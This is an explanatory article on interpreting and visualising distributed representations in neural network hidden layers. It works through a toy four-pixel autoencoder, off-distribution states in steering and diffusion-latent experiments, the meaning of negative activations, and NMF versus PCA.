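# Visualising what a hidden layer represents when its meaning is spread across many neurons

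## What is a hidden layer's state, and what would it mean to see it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of intermediate lists. In a network that classifies photographs, the first list holds the colour values of every pixel and the last holds a probability for each label, such as "Labrador retriever". The steps in between are the *hidden layers*. Visualising a hidden layer means producing something, usually an image but sometimes a phrase, that shows what the numbers in that layer represent. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) explains that researchers do this to judge how a network will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and out of scientific curiosity.

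The main obstacle is that meaning often lies in a pattern across hundreds of numbers. A combination of positive and negative values may correspond to a floppy ear, while no single value corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

### Units, layers and states

Researchers call the elements of a network *units*, or neurons, after a loose analogy with brain cells. Each unit outputs one number, its activation. The basic arithmetic has changed little since Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described it. Every connection between two units has a strength, the *weight*, and the influence of unit *i* on unit *j* is the activation of *i* times that weight. Unit *j* adds up all the influences on it and passes the sum through a nonlinear function *f*:

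a_j = f(w_j1·a_1 + w_j2·a_2 + … + b_j)

Here b_j is a constant called the bias. Activity in one unit raises the sum in the other if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

The most familiar choice of *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 1 and −1, and no bias. Inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 2, so the unit outputs 2, while inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −2, so it outputs 0. ReLU works elementwise, which means each unit's output depends only on its own sum. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

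A *layer* is a group of units that the network computes at the same step. For a given input, the list of activations of all the units in a layer is the layer's *state*, or activation vector. The state has no negative numbers after ReLU, but it can have both positive and negative numbers before ReLU or in layers without it. The weights stay fixed after training, but the state changes with each input.

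A convolutional vision network runs the same set of detectors at every position in the image, so the units in a layer form a three-dimensional block, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the *channel*, meaning which detector is running. A single unit is one channel at one position, so a block with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels holds 98,000 units. A sheet through the block shows one channel at all positions, and a column shows all 500 channels at one position, which together are the layer's state at that position.

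### Why the two ends are readable and the middle is not

People fixed the meaning of the input and output layers before training began. Each input number is the red, green or blue value of a particular pixel, which a screen can display. Each output number is the probability of a class that someone has named. Nobody assigns a meaning to a hidden unit. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and Smolensky points out that because hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs, nobody specifies what their values should be.

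Even the order of the channels is arbitrary. If two channels are swapped, together with all their connections, the network still computes the same function, whereas swapping two pixels in a photograph damages the photograph. The position axes of the block are an exception because they still line up with the image. A heat map of one channel laid over the photograph therefore shows *where* a detector responded, but not what it responded to.

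### Activation space, directions and bases

Geometry is a convenient way to describe patterns across many units. *Feature Visualization* (2017) defines *activation space* as all possible combinations of unit activations. With two units, this space is a plane, and each state is a point whose horizontal coordinate is one unit's activation and whose vertical coordinate is the other's. With 500 units, the space has 500 axes and we can't draw it, but the arithmetic is the same.

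A *direction* in this space is a fixed weighted sum of units, with positive or negative weights. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gives a direction whose picture is a black-and-white mosaic. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit.

The *dot product* measures how much of a direction is in a state. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For the state (2, 0, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), it is 1.2 + 0 + 4 = 5.2. For the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6), it is 1.6 + 0 − 3 = −1.4, so the state points partly the opposite way. The direction should have length 1, as both of these do, or the result will grow with the size of its weights. If two directions overlap, their dot products count some of the same activity twice, so adding up the directions, each multiplied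 by its dot product, will not generally give the state back.

Every unit computes a weighted sum, which is the dot product of its weights and the previous layer's state. Each unit therefore already measures one direction in that layer's activation space.

A *basis* is a set of axes in which to write a state. The computer stores the state in the unit basis, which has one axis per unit, but other bases describe it equally well. If a layer of two units is in the state (2, 2), we can turn the axes by 45 degrees so that one new axis measures what the units have in common and the other measures their difference. The same state is then roughly (2.8, 0), with one active coordinate instead of two. ReLU, however, acts only along the unit axes. It would cut the state (2, −2) to (2, 0), even though that state has no negative coordinate in the turned basis.

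### Three things to picture

A picture of a hidden layer may show a single unit, a direction (a weighted combination of units) or the layer's whole state. Units and directions are part of the network, so a good picture of one should hold across inputs and show what kind of input makes the unit's activation or the weighted sum large. The usual method is activation maximisation, which searches for an input that produces the strongest possible response. A state is the layer's response to one particular input, so a picture of it should show what the layer has kept of that input. The usual method is inversion, which searches for an input whose state matches the given one.

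Activation maximisation raises one number and leaves the others free, whereas inversion has to match every number in the state. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because any state can also be used as a direction by taking its numbers as weights and ignoring its length. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this at every position of a layer to produce a grid of small images. It then resizes each image according to the length of the state at that position, because the images alone do not show how strong the response was.

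### Cause and content

We can ask which inputs cause an activation, and which image it stands for, meaning the image the network was given when the activation occurred. One picture need not answer both questions, and the clearest demonstration of this comes from brain imaging.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so the weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who took a large weight as a sign of the signal would wrongly conclude that channel 2 contained it. In a second example, channel 2 alone barely distinguishes two conditions (its correlation with the correct answer is 0.04), but the optimal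 classifier gives it twice the weight of channel 1 because it cancels noise, raising the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

In *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues extended the argument to image networks. They call a unit's weights its *filter*. Its *pattern* is the direction in the data along which its output varies. In a two-pixel image, suppose an object brightens the left pixel by *y* and the general lighting brightens both pixels by *ε*, so the image is (y + ε, ε). To output *y* whatever the lighting, a unit needs the filter (1, −1). If *y* is 0.5 and *ε* is 2, the image is (2.5, 2) and the unit outputs 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

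There are two ways to draw what this unit represents. The first picture, the filter, shows which change of a given size raises the unit's output fastest. It has a bright left pixel beside a dark right one, even though the object never darkens either pixel. The second picture, the pattern, shows how the image varies with the output. It is the covariance of the image with the output, divided by the variance of the output. If object and lighting vary independently, this comes to (1, 0), a bright left pixel with nothing on the right. Both pictures are correct, but the filter depends only on the network, while the pattern would change if the network were given different images.

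Kindermans and colleagues tested whether this matters beyond two-pixel images, using VGG16, a standard image classifier. For every unit, they estimated the signal in its input, subtracted it, and measured how well a weighted sum of the remainder could still predict the unit's output. The remainder predicted the output less well when they estimated the signal with directions learned from data than with directions taken from the weights. They conclude that real networks work largely as the toy example does, with weights shaped by what a unit has to cancel. The test somewhat favours their method, since they chose the learned directions to do well on this measure, but a separate experiment with degraded images gave a similar result.

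The distinction also matters for a simpler way of studying a unit, collecting the photographs that activate it most. Such photographs mix the causes of the response with whatever tends to appear alongside them. *Feature Visualization* gives this as a reason to synthesise images instead, because optimisation separates causes from mere correlates. That is a good reason if the aim is to find causes, but the correlates are part of what an activation indicates about an ordinary photograph. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) draws a similar distinction for features with names, such as grammatical categories. Predicting the features from the activations and explaining the activations by the features each give information that the other does not.

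Neither answer settles what a unit is for. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its units came to respond to much the same inputs as cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists commonly believed to detect edges or bars, so an observer who knew only what drove the units would have misjudged their function. Lehky and Sejnowski argue that one must also look at a unit's outgoing connections, its "projective field". Lecture slides from NYU (2020) describe the same two sides of matrix multiplication in general. In a layer, each unit's sum is a dot product of the layer's input with the unit's incoming weights, and each unit's activation scales a fixed column of outgoing weights, which is added to the sums in the next layer.

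### Local and distributed codes

Whether a single unit is worth picturing depends on how a network spreads information across its units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, use the terms that are now standard. They call a representation *local* if it uses one unit for each thing represented. In a *distributed* representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in representing many things.

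Hinton and colleagues grant that local codes are easier to build and understand, but they favour distributed codes for their efficiency and generalisation. If a network with a local code learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections of the chimpanzee unit change and the gorilla unit is unaffected. In a distributed code, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, so a change to the connections for one automatically carries over, partly, to the other. The drawback is that no single unit serves as what they call a "handle", which lets the designer know what each part of the network stands for.

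Smolensky turned this into a general hypothesis about how intuitive thought works. He proposed that concepts are complex patterns over many units, and that each unit belongs to many such patterns. He rejected the idea that a unit means roughly what a word means. In his example, a model that converts English verbs to the past tense, the verb "go" is a large pattern of activity over very fine features of sound, and no unit stands for the verb itself. He traced the corresponding idea about the brain to Donald Hebb and Karl Lashley, around 1950.

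However, "distributed" can describe more than one arrangement. In an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes them with the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's example of coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. A code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs eight, and represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square" together. A dense code needs only four, since four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns. Each unit in the dense code is on for half of the objects, which may have nothing in common. Olah attributes the saving in the eight-unit code to *composition* and the saving in the four-unit code to *superposition*, which means storing more features than there are units. He treats as trivial the case where a code looks distributed only because someone has rotated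 the axes, as with the state (2, 2) above.

Whether a code is distributed depends on what it is representing. In the eight-unit code, a green square is distributed over two units, but greenness has its own unit. Course slides from the University of Toronto make the same point by defining "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and units. They compare the term to "moving", which is also relative. A picture of what one unit represents would be clear in the eight-unit code but a jumble in the dense code.

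Finding a direction for something does not show that the network has a feature for it. In the sixteen-unit local code, a weighted sum over the four red units predicts redness without error, but Olah notes that it would be odd to say that this code has a feature for red.

Researchers still dispute which of these arrangements trained networks use. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues credit Smolensky with the point that concepts need not line up with units. They nevertheless find that units in language models describe the computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. These autoencoders are small additional networks that researchers train to rebuild each state from a few learned directions.

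## Why can a mixture of activations have a picture when a single active unit has none?

A decoder rebuilds an image by adding up contributions from many units, and a contribution that makes sense as part of the sum may not make sense alone. An example with four pixels and two units can be checked by hand.

### Four pixels and two units

Suppose every image has two rows of two pixels, with pixels 1 and 2 on top and pixels 3 and 4 below. A value of 1 is white and 0 is black. The only two images are a bar across the top, (1, 1, 0, 0), and a bar down the left side, (1, 0, 1, 0). An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, has to pass these images through a hidden layer of two units. Its encoder turns an image into two numbers, the state of the hidden layer, and its decoder turns that state back into an image.

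The decoder in this example is linear. Each unit has a fixed column of four pixel values. The decoder multiplies each column by the unit's activation and adds the results. The two columns are:

d1 = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0)

d2 = (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0)

| State | Sum | Decoded image | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | d1 − d2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | the top bar |
| (1, 1) | d1 + d2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | the left bar |
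| (1, 0) | d1 | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | a faint blend of both bars |
| (0, 1) | d2 | (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) | not an image, since pixel 2 is negative |

The network reproduces both bars exactly, but it needs both units for each one. Unit 1 alone gives a blend, and unit 2 alone gives an image with a negative pixel value, which no screen can display because it would be darker than black. Display software would have to replace that value. If it used 0, a viewer would see one grey dot at the bottom left and might conclude that the unit detects dots.

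Unit 2 compares two pixels rather than detecting an object. The encoder computes its activation as pixel 3 minus pixel 2, which is −1 for the top bar and 1 for the left bar. A picture needs a value for every pixel, and the difference between two pixels does not give the value of either one. Similarly, knowing that two people's ages differ by four years does not give either age without another fact, such as the sum of the ages. Here unit 1 provides the other fact. Its activation is a weighted sum, (2 × pixel 1 + pixel 2 + pixel 3) / 3, which is 1 for both bars.

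If the bars can be fainter, an image with the top bar at strength *a* and the left bar at strength *b* has the state (*a* + *b*, *b* − *a*). Unit 1 holds the total strength of the two bars, and unit 2 holds the left bar's strength minus the top bar's.

### Other axes give the same images

We could have built the network with one unit holding *a* = (h1 − h2)/2 and the other holding *b* = (h1 + h2)/2, where h1 and h2 are the old activations. The decoder columns would then be d1 − d2 and d1 + d2, which are the top bar and the left bar. The top bar would have the state (1, 0) and the left bar (0, 1), so each unit would have a perfect picture when active alone. The network would still produce the same images.

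The general argument takes one line. Write *h* for the state, *D* for the matrix whose columns are the units' pixel values, and *x* for the decoded image. For any invertible matrix *R*, meaning any change of axes that can be undone,

x = Dh = (DR⁻¹)(Rh)

When the states change from h to Rh and the decoder from D to DR⁻¹, the two changes cancel. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) applies the same argument to the whole network. If W1 is the encoder and W2 the decoder, the training error on the data X is the squared size of X − W2W1X. This error depends only on the product W2W1, so replacing (W1, W2) with (RW1, W2R⁻¹) leaves it unchanged.

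With *k* hidden units, the product W2W1 that minimises the error projects the data onto its top *k* principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Training therefore determines which *k*-dimensional space of images the network can reproduce, but not which axes the units use within that space. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that this choice of axes is the only freedom left. In the version of their theorem given in *PCAE* (2026), an encoder and decoder are optimal if and only if they are the principal directions combined with some invertible matrix and its inverse.

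R can be any invertible matrix, so for a layer of 64 units it has 4,096 free entries. If one set of axes gives every unit a good picture, reordering or rescaling the units would preserve the pictures, but rescaling uses only 64 of those free entries. A training run that starts from random weights would reach such axes only by luck, unless something other than the reconstruction error favoured them.

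Some language programs, for example, represent words as lists of numbers called word vectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) observe in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that these vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space, and infer that their individual units are unlikely to carry meaning.

### Fixed axes are not always readable axes

Training usually adds other terms to the reconstruction error, commonly *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Kunin and colleagues prove that weight decay narrows the freedom from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, because stretching the axes increases the penalty.

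In the four-pixel example, a light penalty on the squared weights steers training away from the only axes on which both units have a clean picture. With the smallest encoder weights that work, the squared weights sum to about 5.33 for the network with one unit per bar and 4.67 for the network with d1 and d2. The minimum is 4, which requires perpendicular decoder columns of length 1. The columns for the two bars are not perpendicular because the bars share pixel 1, and rotating them doesn't change the angle between them.

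Other training terms fix the axes completely. A *variational autoencoder* adds noise to its hidden states during training and penalises departures from a standard bell curve. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that the linear version recovers the individual principal directions, apart from their order and scale. But if the two bars vary in strength independently and by the same amount, their principal directions are the sum of the bars and the difference between them, which are the directions of d1 and d2. A network with fixed axes would therefore still learn the blend and the comparison that we began with.

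So arbitrary axes cannot be the whole explanation. Unit 2 has no picture on these axes because of *cancellation*, where the network relies on other units to subtract part of what each unit adds. When the decoder draws the top bar, unit 1 adds 0.5 to pixel 3 and unit 2 subtracts it. In Haufe and colleagues' brain-imaging example, the heartbeat channel cancels interference on the way into a measurement, whereas here the units cancel parts of each other's contributions to the decoder's output.

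Cancellation does not require negative activations. Suppose the decoder columns are (1, 3, −2, 0) and (0, −1, 1, 0). The top bar is then the first column plus twice the second, and the left bar is the first plus three times the second. Both states, (1, 2) and (1, 3), are entirely positive, yet each column contains a negative pixel and neither is an image. What matters is that contributions of opposite sign meet in the same pixel, whether the minus comes from the activation or from the column. (What a negative activation stands for is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

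We can test for these two causes separately. To test for arbitrary axes, we can retrain the network from a different random start. If the axes are arbitrary, the units will differ between runs but span the same space. To test for cancellation, we can compare the sizes of the separate contributions to each pixel with their total, using the state of an ordinary image. In pixel 3 of the top bar, the contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, so their sizes add up to 1 but their total is 0. With one unit per bar, no pixel of either bar has such a gap. A plain linear autoencoder may have both arbitrary axes and cancellation, since most arbitrary axes involve some cancellation. If the same cancelling units appeared in every run, arbitrary axes would not be the cause.

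### States that no ordinary input produces

A single active unit may also have no picture because ordinary inputs rarely activate one unit and leave the rest at zero. Such a pattern is an *off-distribution state*, meaning one the decoder never received in training.

In the four-pixel example with only two images, neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) ever occurs. If the bars can also appear together at any strength, an image with both at half strength produces (1, 0), so the faint blend is the correct picture of unit 1 active alone. The state (0, 1), with only unit 2 active, is still impossible, because when the total amount of bar is 0 there is no bar of either kind, and the difference must also be 0.

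A linear decoder fails predictably, because its output halfway between two states is the average of the two images. Training shapes a nonlinear decoder's output on the states that inputs produce, but its output on other states may be anything. To detect this problem, we can record the states that real inputs produce and check whether the state with a single active unit lies near any of them. If it does not, and the decoder works well on the recorded states, a garbled picture may result from the unfamiliar state rather than from the unit itself.

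### The mountain-car experiment

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026 by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes a clear case of this. It involves a small *world model*, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. The surroundings are "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car rolls back and forth in a valley. Given the current video frame and a push left or right, the network predicts the next frame.

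*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose encoder turns each frame of 128 by 128 pixels into a state of 64 numbers. A recurrent layer, which carries information over from earlier frames, combines this state with the push. A decoder then produces the change from the current frame to the next. Encoder states recorded from 100 runs lay close to a curve in the 64-dimensional space. Neighbouring points on the curve corresponded to neighbouring positions of the car.

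They then took the states for a car at position −0.4 and a car at 0.4, and moved from one to the other in 20 steps by two routes. One route followed the curve, and the decoded car moved smoothly up the hill. The other was a straight line, where each step is a weighted average of the two valid states. On this route, the car became blurred or ambiguous in position, then jumped to the end point. Goodfire describes the regions between valid states as "voids" in which the output is garbled. Some straight lines cross another part of the curve, where the car appears at a position unrelated to either end.

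The jumps happen because the curve folds back on itself, so two states can be close together even though they stand for distant positions. The left wall and the goal, for instance, have neighbouring states, perhaps because both look distinctive. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the distances between states with the distances between the positions those states implied. The correlation was 0.99 when they measured the distances between states along the curve, but only 0.06 when they measured them in a straight line.

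The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because both distances come from the same encoder states. For this network, the researchers calculated the implied position from how close each encoder state lay to the average state for each position, rather than reading it from the predicted frames. According to the online demonstration's caption, Goodfire made the displayed frames by blending the 20 nearest real frames, so blur there means that no real state is nearby, not that the decoder failed. The evidence of decoder failure is the decoded frames in the paper, which come from one small network.

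A second experiment by the same researchers is more direct because it used a network's own predictions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its states for each answer. These averages form a rough circle in day order. When the researchers replaced the model's state with points on a straight line from one day's average to another's, the predicted probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also reports that some of the predicted words were not days.

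Predictions strayed further from the model's normal ones along straight lines (a score of 0.93) than along paths around the circle (0.34). Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the straight-line method replaced the entire state, whereas the circular method changed only 64 of its dimensions and kept the rest from the original question.

Neither experiment activated a single unit on its own, but a state with only one active unit is probably further from the valid states than a point between two of them is. The mountain-car encoder ends with *layer normalisation*, which shifts and scales the 64 numbers so that their average is 0. One active unit and 63 zeros cannot average 0, so no frame could produce that state unless a learned offset follows the normalisation. The midpoint of two valid states at least has the right average.

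### Evidence from image generators

Image generators fail in a similar way, and on a larger scale. A *diffusion model* starts with a long list of random numbers, the *latent*, and removes noise from it step by step until an image remains. The latent is closer to an input than to a hidden state, but it is a useful test case because we know exactly what the network is trained to receive: numbers that look like independent draws from a standard bell curve.

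In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) tested mixtures of latents in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They took 50 photographs from each of 50 classes and ran the generator backwards to find a latent for each photograph. They then paired latents within a class, generated images from three points between each pair, and used a separate classifier to identify each image's class.

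| Method of mixing | Images with the correct class | Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.92% | 199 |
| Path along a sphere | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Straight line, then rescaled | 67.4% | 38.9 |

The effect of averaging random numbers explains most of this. A latent in this model has 36,864 entries, so its length is almost always close to 192, the square root of 36,864. Independent random numbers partly cancel when averaged, so the midpoint of two latents has a length of only about 136, and practically no random draw is that short. Dividing the midpoint by 0.71 restores its length and makes the image recognisable again. Because this leaves the proportions of the two latents unchanged, the images failed because the midpoint was too short to resemble the latents used in training, not because the latents were mixed.

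A latent needs more than the right length to produce a picture. Bodin and colleagues also tried latents whose entries were all the same number, scaled to the ideal length, and generation failed. It also failed for a latent of all zeros, even though zero is the most probable value of the bell curve at every entry. They did not test a latent with one active entry and 36,863 zeros, but it would presumably fail too, because even when rescaled to the ideal length it would look nothing like random noise.

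Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, found another such property in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 when they averaged the latents of up to 96 photographs of tree frogs. Plain averages gave washed-out images. Rescaling the averages to the usual length helped for small groups of photographs, but large groups still gave degenerate results because the latents shared a slight bias. Averaging shrinks the random part of the latents but not the bias, so restoring the length amplifies the bias by roughly the square root of the number of photographs, or nearly ten times for 96.

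Landolsi and Kahl also tested where the failure arises by adding a constant offset to the top quarter of a latent, either before the noise-removal steps or after them, just before the final decoder. The early offset was much more disruptive than the late one, which affected only the matching part of the image and was hardly noticeable until it was large. They conclude that the sensitive component was the network that predicts the noise, not the decoder. The harm an unusual state does therefore depends on which component processes it next.

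*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common ways of altering a network's activations push them outside their natural range, which complicates the use of any picture made from an artificial state. Sometimes the shift is harmless because changes in that direction don't affect later layers. In other cases it triggers computations that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

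*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such dormant computations can even produce the expected result, and that in a real network there is no ground truth for distinguishing the harmless cases from the misleading ones. A garbled picture of a lone unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit means nothing. Likewise, a clear picture from an artificial state is weaker evidence than one from a state that a real image produced.

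### When a single unit does have a picture

A single unit can still have a picture, as in the version of the four-pixel network with one unit per bar. The change-of-axes argument shows only that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct its input equally well whether or not its units are meaningful. The argument depends on the layer being linear. A function such as ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, removes most of the freedom to change axes, but whether this makes the units meaningful has to be tested by experiment.

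Early comparisons of single units with random mixtures of units gave different results. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most activated each, found that both sets seemed equally coherent, and concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole. *Feature Visualization* reports that random mixtures often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. If the directions of single units were no different from any others, the two rates should be the same, so a consistent gap would suggest that something in these networks favours single units.

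A unit can also have a picture under one method and not under another. Decoding a lone unit fixes every other activation at zero, whereas activation maximisation leaves the others free. Unit 2 of the four-pixel network responds most strongly to any image in which pixel 3 is white and pixel 2 is black, whatever the other two pixels are. The left bar is one such image, and a search could easily return it. Unit 2 would then have a recognisable picture, although it has none when active alone, but the left bar produces the state (1, 1), not (0, 1).

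## What does a negative activation stand for?

In the four-pixel network, unit 2 has an activation of 1 for the left bar and −1 for the top bar. Both values correspond to definite images, so the minus sign doesn't mean that anything is missing. In other networks a negative activation may mean much less, and in some layers it can't occur.

### Which layers can hold negative values

After ReLU a layer has no negative activations, although the weighted sum that goes in, called the *pre-activation*, can be negative.

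Many language models use smoother functions instead. GELU multiplies the sum by the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below it, and SiLU (also called Swish) multiplies it by a similar fraction between 0 and 1. *The Sign Code* (2026) describes these functions as shrinking the negative side without removing it. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, and SiLU's never below about −0.28. The size of a negative output doesn't show how negative the sum was, because both curves dip and then return towards zero as the sum becomes more negative. For GELU, sums of −0.25 and −1.5 both give about −0.1, while −5 gives almost exactly 0.

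Gated units can produce large values of either sign. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the language models that use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, the gate and the linear input, and multiplies them after passing the gate through SiLU:

activation = SiLU(gate) × linear input

With a gate of 3 and a linear input of −2, the activation is about −5.7. The unit then multiplies this activation by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer of the model takes as input and adds to. No nonlinear function acts on the total itself, so its entries can also take any value.

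In a gated unit, which side counts as negative is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the unit's effect unchanged, because the activation and the output weights it multiplies both change sign. The signs in a ReLU unit can't be reversed this way without changing its effect.

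### What the minus sign could mean

There are at least five ways to read a negative activation, and each predicts something that we can test.

| Reading | Test |
|---|---|
| The opposite of what the positive side shows | Show people only the inputs with high activations, and ask them to pick out the input with the lowest |
| Evidence against what the positive side shows | Set the negative values to zero, and check whether the network starts to report that thing where it is absent |
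| A second, unrelated meaning | Describe the inputs at each end separately, and check whether removing the negative values harms a different ability from removing the positive ones |
| A correction to what other units contribute | Remove the negative contribution, and look for something in the output that was not in the input |
| Below average | Add the unit's mean activation back, and see whether the minus sign disappears |

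If someone has subtracted a mean from the activations, a negative value means that the activation was below that mean. Suppose a ReLU unit has activations of 0, 0 and 3 for three photographs. Its mean is 1, so after subtraction the values are −1, −1 and 2, and −1 means only that the unit was off. Layer normalisation subtracts a different mean, the average over all the units in the layer for one input. A negative value then means that the unit is less active than the layer's average for that input, even if it is more active than it usually is.

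More than one reading of a negative activation can be true at once. In the four-pixel network, opposite inputs give unit 2 its two signs, and its −1 also corrects the decoder's output. Without the −1, the decoded top bar would contain a trace of the left bar.

### Splitting a signed unit in two

We can replace any signed unit with two ReLU units. Unit 2 computes pixel 3 minus pixel 2, so the replacements are:

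p = ReLU(pixel 3 − pixel 2), which responds to "left rather than top"

n = ReLU(pixel 2 − pixel 3), which responds to "top rather than left"

The old activation is p − n. The left bar gives p = 1 and n = 0, and the top bar gives p = 0 and n = 1. If the decoder uses column d2 for p and −d2 for n, it produces the same images as before, without any negative activations.

The split removes the negative activation, but neither new unit is a bar detector. If an image has both bars at equal strength, they still cancel and leave both units at zero, whereas two bar detectors would both respond. Decoding n alone gives (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), which still has a negative pixel.

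The positive and negative halves of a signed unit are its *poles*. Each pole can be written as a separate ReLU unit, so we can interpret each one without assuming that the other means the opposite.

### Faces made of ghosts and faces made of parts

To prevent cancellation, the pictures that the decoder adds up must also contain no negative numbers. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung tried this in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999), using 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. They compared several ways of rebuilding all the photographs from a set of 49 pictures.

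Each method starts from a table *V* with one column of pixel values per photograph, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

V ≈ WH

Each column of *W* is one of the 49 pictures, like a unit's column in a decoder. Each column of *H* gives how much of each picture goes into one face, like the state of a hidden layer.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) minimises the squared error, ‖V − WH‖². It requires the columns of *W* to be perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and the amounts in *H* to be uncorrelated. Both tables may contain negative numbers. Most users subtract the average image first, so the columns of *W* describe departures from it.

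*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) allows no negative numbers in *W* or *H*. A common version minimises the same squared error as PCA. In the 1999 paper, Lee and Seung instead maximised

Σ [V log(WH) − WH]

summed over every pixel of every photograph. This makes the photographs as probable as possible if each pixel is a random count whose average is the corresponding entry of WH.

PCA produced ghostly images of whole faces, with light and dark areas spread across each image. It builds a particular face by adding some of these images and subtracting others, and many of them don't look like anything recognisable on their own. NMF produced patches resembling mouths, noses and other parts of a face, which it combines only by addition.

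The difference arises because NMF can't subtract. If a PCA picture adds a moustache to a face that lacks one, another picture can take it away. In NMF, a picture that contains too much causes an error in every face that uses it, which favours small pieces that many faces share. Lee and Seung connected the idea to the brain, where firing rates can't be negative.

NMF gives up some accuracy, since its squared error can't be lower than that of PCA (without the mean subtracted) for the same number of pictures. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports a similar trade-off when NMF groups the activations of a hidden layer.

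### When addition alone does not give parts

The face result depended on the photographs, which were frontal views aligned by hand. In 2001, Stan Li and colleagues applied NMF to another face collection, the ORL database, and got pictures that covered the whole face instead of parts. Patrik Hoyer reproduced both results in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004). He recovered parts from the ORL faces by also requiring each picture to be sparse, with most of its pixels near zero.

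Hoyer also tried patches of natural scenes, whose contrast values can be positive or negative. Because NMF requires non-negative input, he split each value into two channels, one for brighter than the surroundings and one for darker, much as we split unit 2. Plain NMF did not find parts in these patches either.

The four-pixel images show one way NMF can fail. If some images contain only the top bar and others only the left bar, NMF with two pictures has to find the bars, though their order and brightness may differ. But if every image contains both bars, and neither is ever more than twice as strong as the other, NMF could use either the bars or the two blends (3, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 2, 0). Adding the blends in different amounts rebuilds every image exactly without negative numbers, so the bars score no better on the objective.

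David Donoho and Victoria Stodden worked out conditions that rule out such failures in *When does non-negative matrix factorization give a correct decomposition into parts?* (2003). Roughly, each part must have a pixel that no other part uses, and the parts must appear in all their combinations. They tested NMF on drawings of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. It separated the limbs, but the torso left faint traces in the limb pictures because it was present in every drawing.

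So the units of a layer without negative activations do not necessarily stand for parts. There is even less reason to expect this of a ReLU layer than of NMF, because ReLU restricts only the activations, and the weights can still be negative.

### Picturing the negative side

The simplest way to picture a unit's negative side is to collect the images with the lowest activations. *Feature Visualization* also mentions running activation maximisation in reverse, to search for an image that makes the activation as low as possible.

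Neither method works on the output of a ReLU unit. Every image that leaves the unit off gives an output of zero, so these images can't be ranked. Small changes to such an image usually don't change the output either, so the search has no direction to follow. Researchers therefore use the pre-activation. This also makes sense with GELU, because its lowest output comes from a pre-activation of about −0.75, not from the most negative one.

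Even then, the pictures can mislead. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with ReLU layers. In its first layer, the least activating images looked like the most activating ones with their colours reversed. For example, a unit that responded most to orange above black responded least to black above orange. In late layers, the pairing of most and least activating images seemed arbitrary.

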